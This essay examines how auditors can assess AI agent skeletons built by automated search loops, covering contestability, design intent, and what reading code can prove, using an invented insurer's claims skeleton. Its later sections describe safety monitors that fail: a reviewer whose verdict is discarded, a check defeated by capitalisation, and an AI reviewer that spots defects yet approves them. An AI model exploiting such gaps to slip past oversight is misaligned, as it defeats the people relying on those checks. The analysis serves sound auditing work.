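# Auditing AI agents designed by automated search: what readable code can and cannot show

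## Agent skeletons built by automated search

A large language model takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent that can carry out a task with several steps, such as fixing a bug in a program, developers write a program around it called the *agent skeleton*. The skeleton composes prompts, calls the model as often as the task needs, runs tools, stores intermediate results in memory and controls the order of these steps. Many researchers call it a harness or a scaffold, and the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also counts permission limits and feedback channels among its usual contents. The language model that does the task inside the skeleton is the *executor model*.

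*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers still write most skeletons by hand, but since about 2024 researchers have also built systems that write whole skeletons automatically. A search procedure proposes a skeleton, scores it on a set of tasks, stores the result and tries again, often dozens of times. Someone then picks the skeleton that scored highest. No engineer has decided what each part of it is for, but it is ordinary code, usually Python, and the researchers who introduced the method present its readability as a safety advantage. Auditors need to know how much that readability helps.

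### Draft, critique, vote

Take a sum from MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics problems in several languages. A neighbourhood has 60 dogs and two cats for every dog, and the rabbits number 12 fewer than the dogs and cats together. How many pets are there? (The answer is 348.)

A simple skeleton for such questions could send the question to the executor model three times, each time with the instruction to reason step by step. It would then send each of the three drafts back with an instruction to look for mistakes and return a corrected answer. Finally, it would return the most common of the three corrected answers. If one draft leaves out the rabbits and arrives at 180, the critique may catch the mistake. If it doesn't, the other two answers can still outvote the wrong one. The whole run takes six calls to the model, and the vote takes a line or two of plain code.

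Even a skeleton this small involves many choices, such as writing three drafts rather than five, showing each critique only one draft, and counting votes rather than using a seventh call to pick the best answer. An engineer who wrote the skeleton could explain these choices, even if the only reason for three drafts was that they fitted the budget. Such choices can greatly affect performance. Lee and colleagues cite a sixfold gap on one benchmark from changing the skeleton around an unchanged model.

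### The search loop

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gives the standard description of how a machine can make these choices. It divides the process into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function.

The search space is the set of skeletons a search can produce. PromptBreeder, an earlier system, varied only the wording of prompts, so it could never produce a skeleton with a different order of steps. Hu and colleagues instead let the search write Python. Because Python can express any computation, the search could in principle produce any skeleton, though a few dozen rounds will produce very few of them.

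The search algorithm determines which candidate comes next. It has to balance refining designs that already score well against trying different ones, because a search that only refines can get stuck. In the systems relevant here, a language model does most of this by taking earlier candidates and their scores and writing a new candidate. The program built around that model is called the *meta agent*, or the proposer in some papers.

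The *evaluation function* is the rule that scores each candidate. Most often the score is the share of questions the candidate answers correctly. Hu and colleagues point out that the function could also cover cost, speed or safety, but they scored only performance in their own experiments.

Run these together and the result is a *search loop*, the repeated cycle of proposing a skeleton, scoring it, and keeping or discarding it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement as an inner harness that manages prompts, memory and tools, with an outer loop that analyses records of its runs in order to improve its code. Lee and colleagues write the goal as a formula, which in simplified notation comes to this:

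$$\mathrm{score}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,R(\mathrm{run}(S, M, t))\,\big], \qquad S_{\mathrm{best}} = \arg\max_{S}\ \mathrm{score}(S)$$

Here $S$ is a skeleton, $M$ is the executor model, which stays fixed, and $t$ is a task drawn from the range the skeleton is meant for. Running the skeleton on the task produces a record of everything that happened, and the reward function $R$ turns that record into a number. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over tasks and over chance variation between runs. The best skeleton is the one with the highest average reward. The formula has no term for whether a person could follow $S$ or why $S$ contains a given part, which matters for an audit.

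Nobody can compute that average over all possible tasks, so the loop estimates it on a finite sample, the *search set*. A skeleton may score well on this set by luck or by fitting quirks of the sample. Researchers therefore set aside other tasks, the *held-out set*, and test the winning skeleton on them.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune first posted their paper in August 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, is simple, and later systems are mostly variations on it. The meta agent starts with a framework of fewer than 100 lines that has functions for calling a model and formatting prompts. It must write a single function that takes a task and returns an answer.

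1. The loop reads the archive, a stored list of skeletons and their scores. Before the first round Hu and colleagues normally seed it with hand-designed agents from the research literature. One is chain-of-thought, which tells the model to reason before it answers; another is LLM-Debate, in which several model calls argue with one another.
2. The meta agent receives the framework code, a description of the task domain and the archive, with an instruction to propose "interestingly new" agents. It first generates a description of its idea in words, then a name, and then the code.
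3. It reviews its own proposal twice. The first review compares the design with the archive for novelty and looks for errors and possible improvements. The second goes over the code again with a list of typical mistakes that Hu and colleagues compiled.
4. The loop runs the new skeleton on the search set and computes its score. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times.
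5. The skeleton goes into the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

A skeleton does not need to beat its predecessors to enter this archive, and weak designs can contribute ideas later. Hu and colleagues trace one case on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule for transforming coloured grids. A pattern that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best appeared in round 3. Varied feedback followed in round 5, assessment by "experts" for specific traits in round 11, and imitation of human feedback in round 12. The best skeleton merged these ideas. It generates five candidate programs and drops any that solve none of the worked examples. The rest receive comments from a simulated human and three expert roles and go through three rounds of revision, after which a last call writes a final answer from the best three. A skeleton's *lineage* is the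 chain of earlier versions from which it descends. Hu and colleagues reconstructed this one by looking back over the run.

These scores are now dated. The meta agent ran on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the executor model was GPT-3.5, which was cheap and already old. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the best skeleton found in 30 rounds reached an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100 (F1 gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer), against 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent. On MGSM, it answered 53.4% of the questions correctly, against 39.0% for LLM-Debate, the strongest of the seven hand-designed agents there. The gains on the other two benchmarks were much smaller, at 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 3.0 points on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The confidence intervals overlapped on both. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked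 the knowledge needed for those questions, which no arrangement of calls could supply.

### What later systems may edit

Later systems differ mostly in how much code the loop may change, and that range has not grown steadily. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) narrowed it by fixing the executor model, its output format and its temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is). It supplied ready-made building blocks such as "Ensemble" and "Review and Revise", and the search varied the prompts and the code that connects the steps. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent edits its own codebase, so the program that does the tasks is also the meta agent. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Lee and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a folder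 with the source code, scores and run records of every earlier candidate, and let it rewrite the entire skeleton. In their most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the task-solving program and the meta agent into one editable program, so the loop can also rewrite the procedure by which it produces the next version. *ADIAS* (2026), which compares several of these methods, ranks *Hyperagents* as the broadest. Some recent work still limits the search more tightly, such as *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), in which the meta agent may change only a documented set of components from an open-source toolkit.

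An auditor needs to know which parts of the code could have come from the search. With AFlow, a person chose the temperature setting, so the auditor can ask that person about it. With a hyperagent, the code that proposed a change in round 40 may differ from the code that proposed one in round 10, so the auditor has to trace the history of both the agent and the code that proposes changes to it.

It is harder to say how far any of this has spread beyond research. The experiments behind these systems use benchmarks, as Zhang and colleagues say of their hyperagents. Several groups, including Meta, have released their code, so a company could run a search loop today, but a public repository doesn't show that anyone relies on the results. The tasks in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* include budget approval, which at least resembles office work. Cost may hold some users back. In *Inefficiencies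 of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) calculated how many questions a searched skeleton must handle before its cost per correct answer drops below that of a hand-designed one. For two of their four datasets the figure was about 15,000, and for the other two the gains never covered the cost of the search.

### The claim about readability

Hu and colleagues argue for code as the search space by saying that it helps interpretation, "since the program code is often readable", and that this also makes debugging easier and improves safety. In their discussion of risk, they make the stronger claim that automated design can produce explicit, interpretable workflows and so reduce the danger of malicious behaviour "through greater controllability and auditability".

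The first statement is easy to accept because it only makes a comparison with searches over networks or graphs, and a page of Python with named steps is surely easier to follow than a table of connection weights. The second statement is a stronger claim with less support. Hu and colleagues do not say what the auditability is greater than. The claim follows fairly directly from the first statement if the comparison is with a search over networks, but a comparison with software that a person designed needs an argument that they do not give. They also do not report an experiment on the point, such as giving skeletons to reviewers and counting the faults they find. They inspected generated code by hand for harmful behaviour but also ran it in isolated containers, which suggests that they did not trust reading alone.

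El and colleagues, who also found that this style of search did worse than one that ignored its own earlier designs, take the opposite view. They write that systems of this kind are "difficult to audit or control prior to deployment" when a loop generates and runs them unchecked. This too is a remark in a safety note, with no experiment to support it. The two groups could both be right, because Hu and colleagues have in mind a finished skeleton that someone can read, while El and colleagues are worried about a loop that generates complex programs and runs them before anyone has read them. An auditor may well face both situations.

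### What people decide and what nobody decides

People still decide a great deal about these systems, so "automated" is slightly misleading. An auditor can ask a person for the reasons behind each of the following decisions.

- **The search space.** Somebody writes the framework and sets what the loop may touch. Lee and colleagues give their meta agent a short guide that names the files it can and cannot modify.
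- **The evaluation function.** Even in the hyperagent experiments, where almost everything else is open to change, people fixed the way of scoring. In the main experiments they also fixed the rule that picks which earlier version to build on.
- **The tasks.** Hu and colleagues searched on 128 questions and tested on 800 for three of their benchmarks, but had only 32 and 166 for GPQA. For ARC they used puzzles from the easy public set with grids no larger than five by five. In AFlow the search set consists of problems on which a blank template's scores varied most from run to run, a sensible economy that also shapes what the search will favour.
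- **The seeds.** These can matter more than one would expect. When Hu and colleagues emptied the archive of hand-designed agents, the DROP score fell from 79.4 to 73.9, but the MGSM score *rose*, from 53.4% to 67.5%. They guess that the familiar designs had narrowed the exploration.
- **The limits.** This covers the number of rounds and repair attempts, the budget (about $300 in model fees for a search on DROP or MGSM) and minimum conditions for survival. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards any agent that does not compile or can no longer edit code.

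People also choose the models, write the meta agent's instructions and pick which skeleton to use, but no person decides whether a particular part belongs in the winning skeleton. The best ARC skeleton consults an "Efficiency Expert", a "Readability Expert" and a "Simplicity Expert" about each program it drafts, even though the evaluation function checks only whether the final grid exactly matches the right answer, and nobody was going to read the drafts. No engineer concluded that readability would help with grid puzzles. The meta agent generated the three roles, and they stayed because the skeleton containing them scored well. The score is for the whole skeleton, so it doesn't show whether the Readability Expert helped, did nothing or did slight harm that other parts made up for. The meta agent also generated a name and a description with the code, but whether such machine-written text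 amounts to a reason is open to dispute.

Human-designed software has this problem too. Programmers copy code they half understand, and they leave companies without writing anything down. But a person normally chose the part, and an auditor can try to find out why.

The auditor may then be looking for design intent or design rationale, which are easy to confuse. *Design intent* is what a designer meant a part to do. In the skeleton that drafts, critiques and votes, the vote might be intended to cancel occasional slips in arithmetic. *Design rationale* is the stated reasons for choosing one design over its alternatives, along with the assumptions behind them. For the vote, the rationale might be that it takes less compute than another model call and that the three drafts are unlikely to make the same mistake. The rationale gives a critic more to work with, because its assumptions can turn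 out to be false. If the model misreads the same Japanese phrase every time, all three drafts will be wrong and the vote will confirm the error. Neither intent nor rationale can simply be read from the program text. Fu and colleagues count it as a virtue of code that people and programs can inspect it, but they place human intent outside what they call code.

An *audit* is an examination of a system against a stated standard, with findings that others can check. To *contest* a system or its output is to challenge it with reasons that its operator must answer. Suppose a skeleton refuses an insurance claim because a critique step overturned a favourable draft. The claimant objects that such a step should not overrule a draft that cites the policy correctly. If the system was built by hand, its operator can give the rationale for that step or admit that there never was one. The operator of a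 searched system has a score on the held-out set and whatever text the meta agent generated alongside the code.

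## What a challenge to a design must appeal to

An auditor who reads the code of a searched skeleton without a standard will find many oddities, as in hand-written software, but can't show that any of them is a fault. The auditor should choose a standard that the code could fail to meet, and do so before reading, because it is easy to choose one afterwards that fits whatever is there. Designers of hand-built software often supply a standard in documents that state what a part should do, but no designer wrote such a document for the individual parts of a searched skeleton.

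Take an invented insurer that used a search loop to build a skeleton for sorting household claims. The search set consisted of old claims with the decisions that the insurer's staff had made on them, and the evaluation function counted matches. In the winning skeleton, two calls to the executor model act as reviewers. Each reads the claim and the policy, decides "pay" or "refuse", and writes out its grounds. If the two agree, the skeleton returns their decision. If they disagree, these lines settle it:

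```python
if first.decision != second.decision:
    return min([first, second], key=lambda answer: len(answer.text))
```

Anyone who knows a little Python can see that the skeleton keeps the shorter answer, but nobody chose that rule for a reason. The meta agent wrote the code for it, and the insurer deployed the winning skeleton.

A pipe bursts under someone's kitchen floor. One reviewer argues in four sentences that the policy excludes gradual leaks, but the plumber's report dates the break to a single night, so the clause on sudden damage applies and the insurer should pay. The other writes, "Refuse. The policy excludes leaks," and the insurer refuses the claim.

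### Output, rule and choice

The claimant can challenge three things. She can challenge the *output* by arguing that the insurer should have paid this claim. Her evidence is the policy and the plumber's report, which can be weighed without reading the code. She can challenge the *rule* by arguing that the length of an answer should not settle any dispute about cover. She can also challenge the *choice* of that rule by arguing that the insurer could have passed split decisions to a member of staff and had no good reason to use length instead.

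A challenge can succeed against one target and fail against another. If the pipe had dripped for months, the refusal may be correct even though the rule is bad. A sensible rule will sometimes give a wrong answer. A rule can also be a poor choice without breaking any obligation, because a better one would have cost the same.

Writers on contestability disagree about how many of these targets the word covers. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) applies it only to the output, defining it as giving the person affected information that she can use to demand that the operator revoke a decision. It treats the justification for deploying the system as a separate matter. The information need not explain anything. Signs that the model was uncertain can help her case, so for the burst pipe the most useful fact may be that the reviewers disagreed. Alfrink and colleagues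 apply the word to systems that stay open to human intervention during design and development as well as after a decision, so their definition also covers the rule and the choice.

Bayamlioglu points out that input data cannot by themselves provide reasons for action. Some norm must connect the facts to the outcome, so a challenger can treat the outcome as an application of that norm and dispute it. Readable code helps her find the norm, which she would have to guess at with a trained network. In the claims skeleton, two lines of code set the norm for split decisions, although the code doesn't show why either reviewer reached its view. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes that one cannot contest a rule, an input or an authority that nobody recorded. The insurer's code records the rule but no authority, because nobody with any authority decided that length should count.

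### The argument that a challenge needs intent

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) gave an early argument that program text is not enough. He holds that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that code and documents are secondary. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he calls this knowledge a theory. A person has the theory of an activity if she can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with, why it is written that way, and how best to change it.

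In one of Naur's two cases, a group he calls B wanted to extend a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, that group A had written. B had the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and A's personal advice. But B several times proposed additions that ignored facilities described at length in the documentation and would have ruined the compiler's structure. Members of A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer effective. Naur concludes that even full documentation fails to convey the most important design ideas. He says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, but he considers it "strictly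 impossible" to re-establish the theory from the documents alone.

By this account, the claims skeleton was never alive, because no programmer ever had a theory of it. An auditor who works out a reason for the length rule is therefore not recovering part of such a theory.

Naur's evidence is thin for this purpose, though. He had two cases, from his own experience or from people he knew, and both are about extending or repairing a program. A claimant needs much less knowledge than a maintainer. She has to show that the length rule is wrong, which she can do without knowing how to add flood cover to the skeleton. Naur also says that every justification rests in the end on the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge, which no document can express. If he is right, an audit could not use that knowledge as its standard even for hand-built software, since other people have to be able to check an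 auditor's findings.

Auditors can do more with the version in Kroll (2018), *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, because it requires records. Kroll rejects the idea that some software is a black box for which nobody can answer. He argues that somebody judged the system fit for a purpose, so somebody can state the grounds for that judgement. In his view, the simplest way to understand a technology is to find out what its designers wanted it to do, how they achieved that, and why they chose that method over others. He therefore considers it insufficient to disclose code and data. He also wants to know who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and whether every alternative would have led to a harmful outcome or only some.

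Someone challenging a choice needs answers to exactly these questions. But Kroll bases this demand on the premise that "All software is designed and built by people", and he adds that information about design decisions is always available. Neither claim is true of the length rule. The insurer can say who ordered the search and who set the score, but it can't say why the skeleton keeps the shorter answer, because nobody made that decision.

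Others ask for reasons without going as far as Kroll. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, say that contesting requires transparency of rationale as well as transparency of the system. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to another party, who may impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. An accountable operator therefore owes the people affected reasons for the design and operation of its system. Those could be the reasons the designer had or any reasons that support the design now. The case for intent depends on the designer's reasons, but I suspect much of its appeal comes from the simpler idea that an operator should be able to defend what it runs.

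### Reasons that people write afterwards

Human designers rarely have the tidy record that this argument assumes they have. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), Parnas and Clements state that no team has ever derived a program step by step from its requirements, and that probably none will. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers discover details halfway through and have to backtrack, people bring in favourite ideas from earlier projects, and managers press them to reuse old code to save money. Parnas and Clements advise teams to write the documents that an ideal process would have produced. When a later change overturns a decision, the team rewrites the documents as if the change had been the original design. They compare this with mathematics, where the published proof is usually very different from the first one that its author found.

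A good design document may therefore be a poor guide to what anyone was thinking at the time. Auditors who accept such documents for hand-built software can't dismiss a rationale for a searched skeleton merely because someone wrote it later. The insurer might write that it keeps the shorter answer because the model pads its answers when the evidence is weak. That reason doesn't explain how the lines got there, but an insurer that adopts it has to defend its assumptions, and the claimant can challenge them. She can ask for the cases in which the reviewers disagreed and check whether the longer answers had weaker evidence behind them.

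The parallel is limited. Parnas and Clements also tell designers to record every alternative they considered, with the reasons for considering and rejecting it, and that part of the document records what actually happened. A search archive may hold dozens of discarded skeletons and their scores, but none that differs from the winner only in how it settles disagreements. In addition, Parnas and Clements write mostly for maintainers, who want to understand a program rather than how it was discovered. A claimant who suspects that the insurer adopted the length rule to cut its payouts does care how the rule came about, and a polished account could mislead her. Kroll similarly warns that explanations of software can become just-so stories that make a wrong idea more believable.

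Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue, as *Record Sufficiency* reports, that explainability alone does not make an algorithmic decision system legitimate, that the system must also be justifiable and contestable, and that explanations and justifications differ in kind. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) develops this distinction. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. A designer's intention is then part of the explanation, not the justification, because people can intend an unacceptable rule and a search can find an acceptable one that nobody intended. Muralidharan and Savulescu, writing on the ethics of transparency, similarly argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves contestability better than seeing the algorithm's inner workings.

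If a challenge to a design doesn't need to appeal to the maker's reasons, it needs another standard. That standard could come from the purposes of the people who ordered the search, norms from outside the system, or the history of what the search kept.

### The purposes behind the search

People at the insurer did have a purpose in ordering the search. Suppose they wanted staff to spend less time on claims and every claim to get the decision that the policy requires. This clearly supports the challenge to the output, because refusing a valid claim defeats that purpose. It also gives some support to the challenge to the rule, since the length of an answer has no obvious connection with what a policy covers. But the insurer can reply that it measured its purpose by agreement with staff decisions, and the skeleton with the length rule agreed with them most often. A purpose as general as "decide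 claims correctly" is compatible with almost any way of settling disagreements, as long as the overall score is high.

Kroll describes how engineers in safety-critical fields begin with invariants, which are properties that must always hold. An aircraft designer may require that a pilot's use of a control always produces a certain movement of the control surfaces, which may mean that each surface needs several actuators in case one fails. The insurer could have helped the auditor by writing an invariant before the search, for instance that only the policy and the evidence may decide between conflicting reviews. The length rule breaks that invariant, and an auditor could establish this by reading two lines. An invariant would be much less useful if the insurer wrote it after seeing the winning skeleton.

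A design's purpose can also be bad. A reviewer can refuse a claim by citing one exclusion, while an argument for payment may have to go through every condition. Refusals could therefore tend to be shorter, and the length rule would tilt split decisions towards refusal. If the insurer's main aim was to pay out less, the rule serves that aim very well, and the claimant needs to challenge it by a standard that the insurer doesn't set.

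### Norms from outside the system

She can already appeal to the insurance contract to challenge the output. If the pipe broke in one night and the policy covers sudden damage, the insurer owes her the money, regardless of how its software works. *Let Me Take Over* makes the more general point that showing a decision to be both correct and permissible requires looking beyond why the system made it, to factors such as its fairness and the actions of other people and systems.

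The rule can be challenged by appealing to the norm that similar claims should be treated alike. Two households with the same damage and the same policy could get opposite decisions because one reviewer happened to add a sentence. That is a fault whether an engineer or a meta agent designed the rule.

Suppose the insurer now produces figures showing that, in 100 split decisions, the shorter answer matched the staff's view 60 times. If the norm requires only accuracy, this is a real but modest defence, since tossing a coin would match about 50 times. If the norm requires decisions on relevant grounds, the figures don't help. Kroll describes a similar case, in which a lender's model learns that the quality of a borrower's clothes correlates with income and so with creditworthiness. He says reviewers should reject the model even if the correlation is strong, because nice clothes don't make anyone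 creditworthy. He bases this on what a credit model is for and on what causes what. He doesn't need to know why anyone let the model use clothing, so his own example weakens the case for appealing to intent.

Henin and Le Métayer proposed a formal framework for the appeal to norms in 2021. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls the idea sound but the framework hard to put into practice, because it requires a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of arguments by strength. For household insurance, someone would have to write out every exclusion and exception in logic and decide how much a plumber's report outweighs a photograph. An auditor can show a breach using a single norm, but certifying that there are no breaches would take something much closer to the full specification.

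External norms also leave many parts of a skeleton undecided. Neither the contract nor fairness determines whether there should be two reviewers or three, and a norm that rules out using length doesn't determine what to use instead.

### Function without a designer

Philosophers of biology have had to account for purposes that nobody intended, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood. Larry Wright proposed in "Functions" (1973) that a thing's function is Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of its being there. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they are not there because of the noise, so making it is not their function. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), tied function to a history of copying, so that a part's function is what earlier copies did that helps explain why there are more of them. Philosophers call this a *selected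 effect*. It helps explain why a part exists and also gives a standard for judging it, because a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping and is therefore defective.

This account seems to fit a search loop very well. If the length rule is there because earlier skeletons that had it agreed with the staff more often, then its function is to produce agreement. An auditor could call the rule defective wherever it fails to produce agreement, perhaps on a new type of policy, even if the rule had no designer.

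This standard is weak, however, because it comes from the evaluation function. On the search set, the better-founded answer may have been the same as the answer staff would have given, in which case the history can't show which one the search selected for. (Philosophers have long disputed, in the same way, whether a frog's tongue-strike is for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things.) If staff used to refuse too many claims, a rule that reproduces their refusals meets this standard perfectly. Selection history can help explain why a rule is there, but it can't tell the claimant whether the rule is acceptable.

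A more damaging objection is that the rule may have no selected effect at all. In "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised biologists for dividing organisms into traits and then inventing a useful purpose for each. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that form whenever a dome is mounted on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architects had wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Traits can likewise be by-products of other traits, and they can also become common by chance. Gould and Lewontin allow that *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something, but that use doesn't explain why they were tiny.

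The length rule could easily be a spandrel. A skeleton with two reviewers has to return one answer, so it needs a way to settle disagreements, and the meta agent may have written the first one it came up with. Or the rule may have been added in the same round as a better prompt that produced the whole gain. Meta Agent Search keeps weak skeletons in its archive, so the rule could even have come from a design that did badly. And if the rule first appeared in the winning skeleton, there were no earlier copies whose success could explain why it is there.

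The search could also plausibly have kept the length rule by chance. Suppose the search set had 128 claims, the reviewers disagreed on six, and exactly one reviewer matched the staff's decision each time. If the shorter answer is right 60% of the time, the length rule gets 3.6 of the six right on average, and a coin flip gets 3. The difference is about half a percentage point on the total score, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide, so the search could hardly have separated a good tie-break from a useless one. An ablation can test whether the rule helps today, but a positive result would not prove that the search kept it for that reason.

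### A choice that nobody made

The lack of a designer does the most damage to the challenge to the choice. If nobody picked length, the claimant cannot show that the insurer picked it to refuse more claims, or that its designer relied on a false assumption. The claimant can again allege bad motive if someone later noticed that the rule favoured refusals and left it in, and can again attack an assumption if the insurer has since adopted a rationale for the rule.

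The claimant can still argue that another rule would have been better. Kroll asks whether a harm comes with every alternative or only with some, and the insurer can test this without relying on anyone's memory by sending the split decisions to staff for a month and comparing the results. The designer of a hand-built system might already know the answer, for example because the team tried this and waiting times doubled. When an automated search produced the design, the insurer has to run the comparison, and the claimant has to persuade it to do so.

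She can also object that the insurer can give no reason for its design. By the definition in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, an operator that cannot justify its design to the people affected has not met its obligation. Kroll is harsher. He calls it malpractice when a system's controllers apply inadequate technology, and he criticizes those who run learning methods on data without considering what the results should capture. The insurer may reply that the skeleton's score on the held-out set justifies it as a whole, and that no engineer explains every line either. That is a fair answer for the number of drafts or the wording of a log message. It is much less convincing for two lines that decide whether a household gets its money, which the person who approved the skeleton could have read.

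## Reading the code

An auditor can prove by reading the insurer's length rule that the skeleton returns the shorter answer whenever the two reviewers' decisions differ, whatever else they write. The same code doesn't show how often the reviewers disagree or how well they interpret a policy, because both depend on text that the executor model generates at run time.

That suggests a test for anything an auditor hopes to learn from the code. *Code alone establishes a property of a skeleton only if the property holds whatever the executor model returns.* In symbols, a property $P$ of the skeleton $S$ passes the test if

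$$P\big(\mathrm{run}(S, r, t)\big)\ \text{ is true for every task } t \text{ and every sequence of replies } r = (r_1, r_2, \dots)$$

Arbitrary replies replace the executor model $M$ from the earlier formula. To apply the test, an auditor can imagine that a hostile stranger types the model's replies. If the stranger can make the property fail, the auditor needs evidence about the model as well as the code. The same applies to any other outside input, such as a web page that a tool fetches. A property that passes the test still holds when the operator swaps the executor model for a newer one.

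### A dozen lines

Suppose the insurer runs a second search, and the winning skeleton can look up documents before it answers.

```python
ALLOWED = {"read_policy": read_policy, "read_claim": read_claim}

def handle(claim_id):
    notes = []
    for _ in range(5):
        step = ask_model(WORKER, claim_id, notes)
        if step.tool is None:
            verdict = ask_model(SAFETY_REVIEWER, step.answer)
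            notes.append(verdict)
            return step.answer
        if step.tool in ALLOWED:
            notes.append(ALLOWED[step.tool](step.argument))
    return "Refer to staff"
```

`WORKER` and `SAFETY_REVIEWER` are prompts. In each round the executor model either names a tool or gives an answer. If it names a tool on the list, the skeleton runs that tool and adds the result to its notes. If it gives an answer, the skeleton sends the answer to a "safety reviewer" in a second call, and the function ends. After five rounds without an answer, the claim goes to a member of staff.

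It helps to start with what the program can do to the outside world and work backwards through the code. This program can run tools and return an answer.

Only one line runs tools, and it can call only the two functions in `ALLOWED`. The skeleton would ignore the hostile stranger's requests for `pay_claim` in every round, so the limit on tools passes the test. The auditor still has to read the two functions, since a function called `read_claim` could also write to a database. `ALLOWED` also doesn't restrict `step.argument`, which comes from the model, so the stranger could ask for someone else's claim and get it. The property "this skeleton reads only the claimant's own file" therefore fails, and an auditor can report that without showing that any model has ever done this. One repair is to pass `claim_id` instead of `step.argument`.

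The round limit also passes. The loop calls the worker for at most five steps, and one of those can lead to a review, so the program makes at most six model calls. It could still fail to finish, because a single call could hang forever unless `ask_model` and the tools have their own time limits. Auditors have some reason to check for this in machine-written code. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) used random input to test ten standard Linux utilities written by humans and new versions written by AI agents. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the originals, and often more so, but they were more likely to hang, for example in an infinite loop.

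The reviewer can affect the outcome only by crashing or hanging. The function returns `step.answer`, which the worker supplied before the review, and nothing changes it afterwards. The reviewer's verdict goes into `notes`, a list that is discarded when the function returns one line later. If the reviewer wrote "this answer is illegal", the function would still return the answer.

Hand-written programs also contain idle checks, often because a developer disconnected one while fixing something else and forgot about it, though the developer may later remember. In a searched skeleton, an idle reviewer can remain indefinitely because an evaluation function that counts correct answers gives the same score with or without it.

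Now suppose the insurer replaces the line that stores the verdict with these two:

```python
            if verdict != "safe":
                return "Refer to staff"
```

The reviewer now has an effect, and the auditor can prove from the code that an answer from the model gets out only if the verdict is exactly "safe". (The auditor could also see from the code that blocking answers only when `verdict == "unsafe"` would have let one through on a verdict of "Unsafe.", with a capital letter and a full stop.) But the code can't show whether the reviewer would ever withhold the word "safe" from a bad answer, because that depends on the model. The reviewer may even identify a fault and still approve the work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong changes to programs. At its high effort setting, Haiku accepted 28 wrong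 changes, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

Reading the code can sometimes prove that a check must fail, though. This reviewer receives the answer but neither the policy nor the claim. A justified refusal and an unjustified one can have the same wording, such as "Refuse. The policy excludes leaks," so no model could tell them apart from the answer alone. Giving the reviewer the missing documents would fix that, but only a trial would show whether it used them well.

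### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits what any general auditing tool can do. It applies to any property that depends on what a program computes rather than how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program ever returns "refuse". For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q, ignores its result, and then returns "refuse". The new program returns "refuse" exactly when Q finishes, so the tool could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the tool cannot exist.

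The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, as the auditor just did with the tool list. The theorem also allows tools that sometimes return "can't tell", and it doesn't apply to questions about the text itself, such as whether a file contains the word `eval`. An operator can use these limits when setting up a search. The insurer, for example, could require fixed loops and explicit tool lists, and discard every candidate that a checking tool can't clear. It would lose some good skeletons, but the ones it kept would be easier to audit.

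In practice, auditors may have more trouble with proofs of the wrong property. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small trial with 12 programming exercises, each in a clean version and a version with a planted defect. Machine-checked proofs succeeded for all 24 versions, including the 12 defective ones. In three of the defective versions, the stated property required too little of the result. An AI auditor that read the same material found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all the clean versions. Someone could likewise prove a property of the dozen lines above that is true but protects nobody, namely that every answer from the model goes to the safety reviewer before the function returns it.

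### Disclosed code

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six other computer scientists and lawyers, argues that disclosing source code is neither sufficient for accountability nor always necessary.

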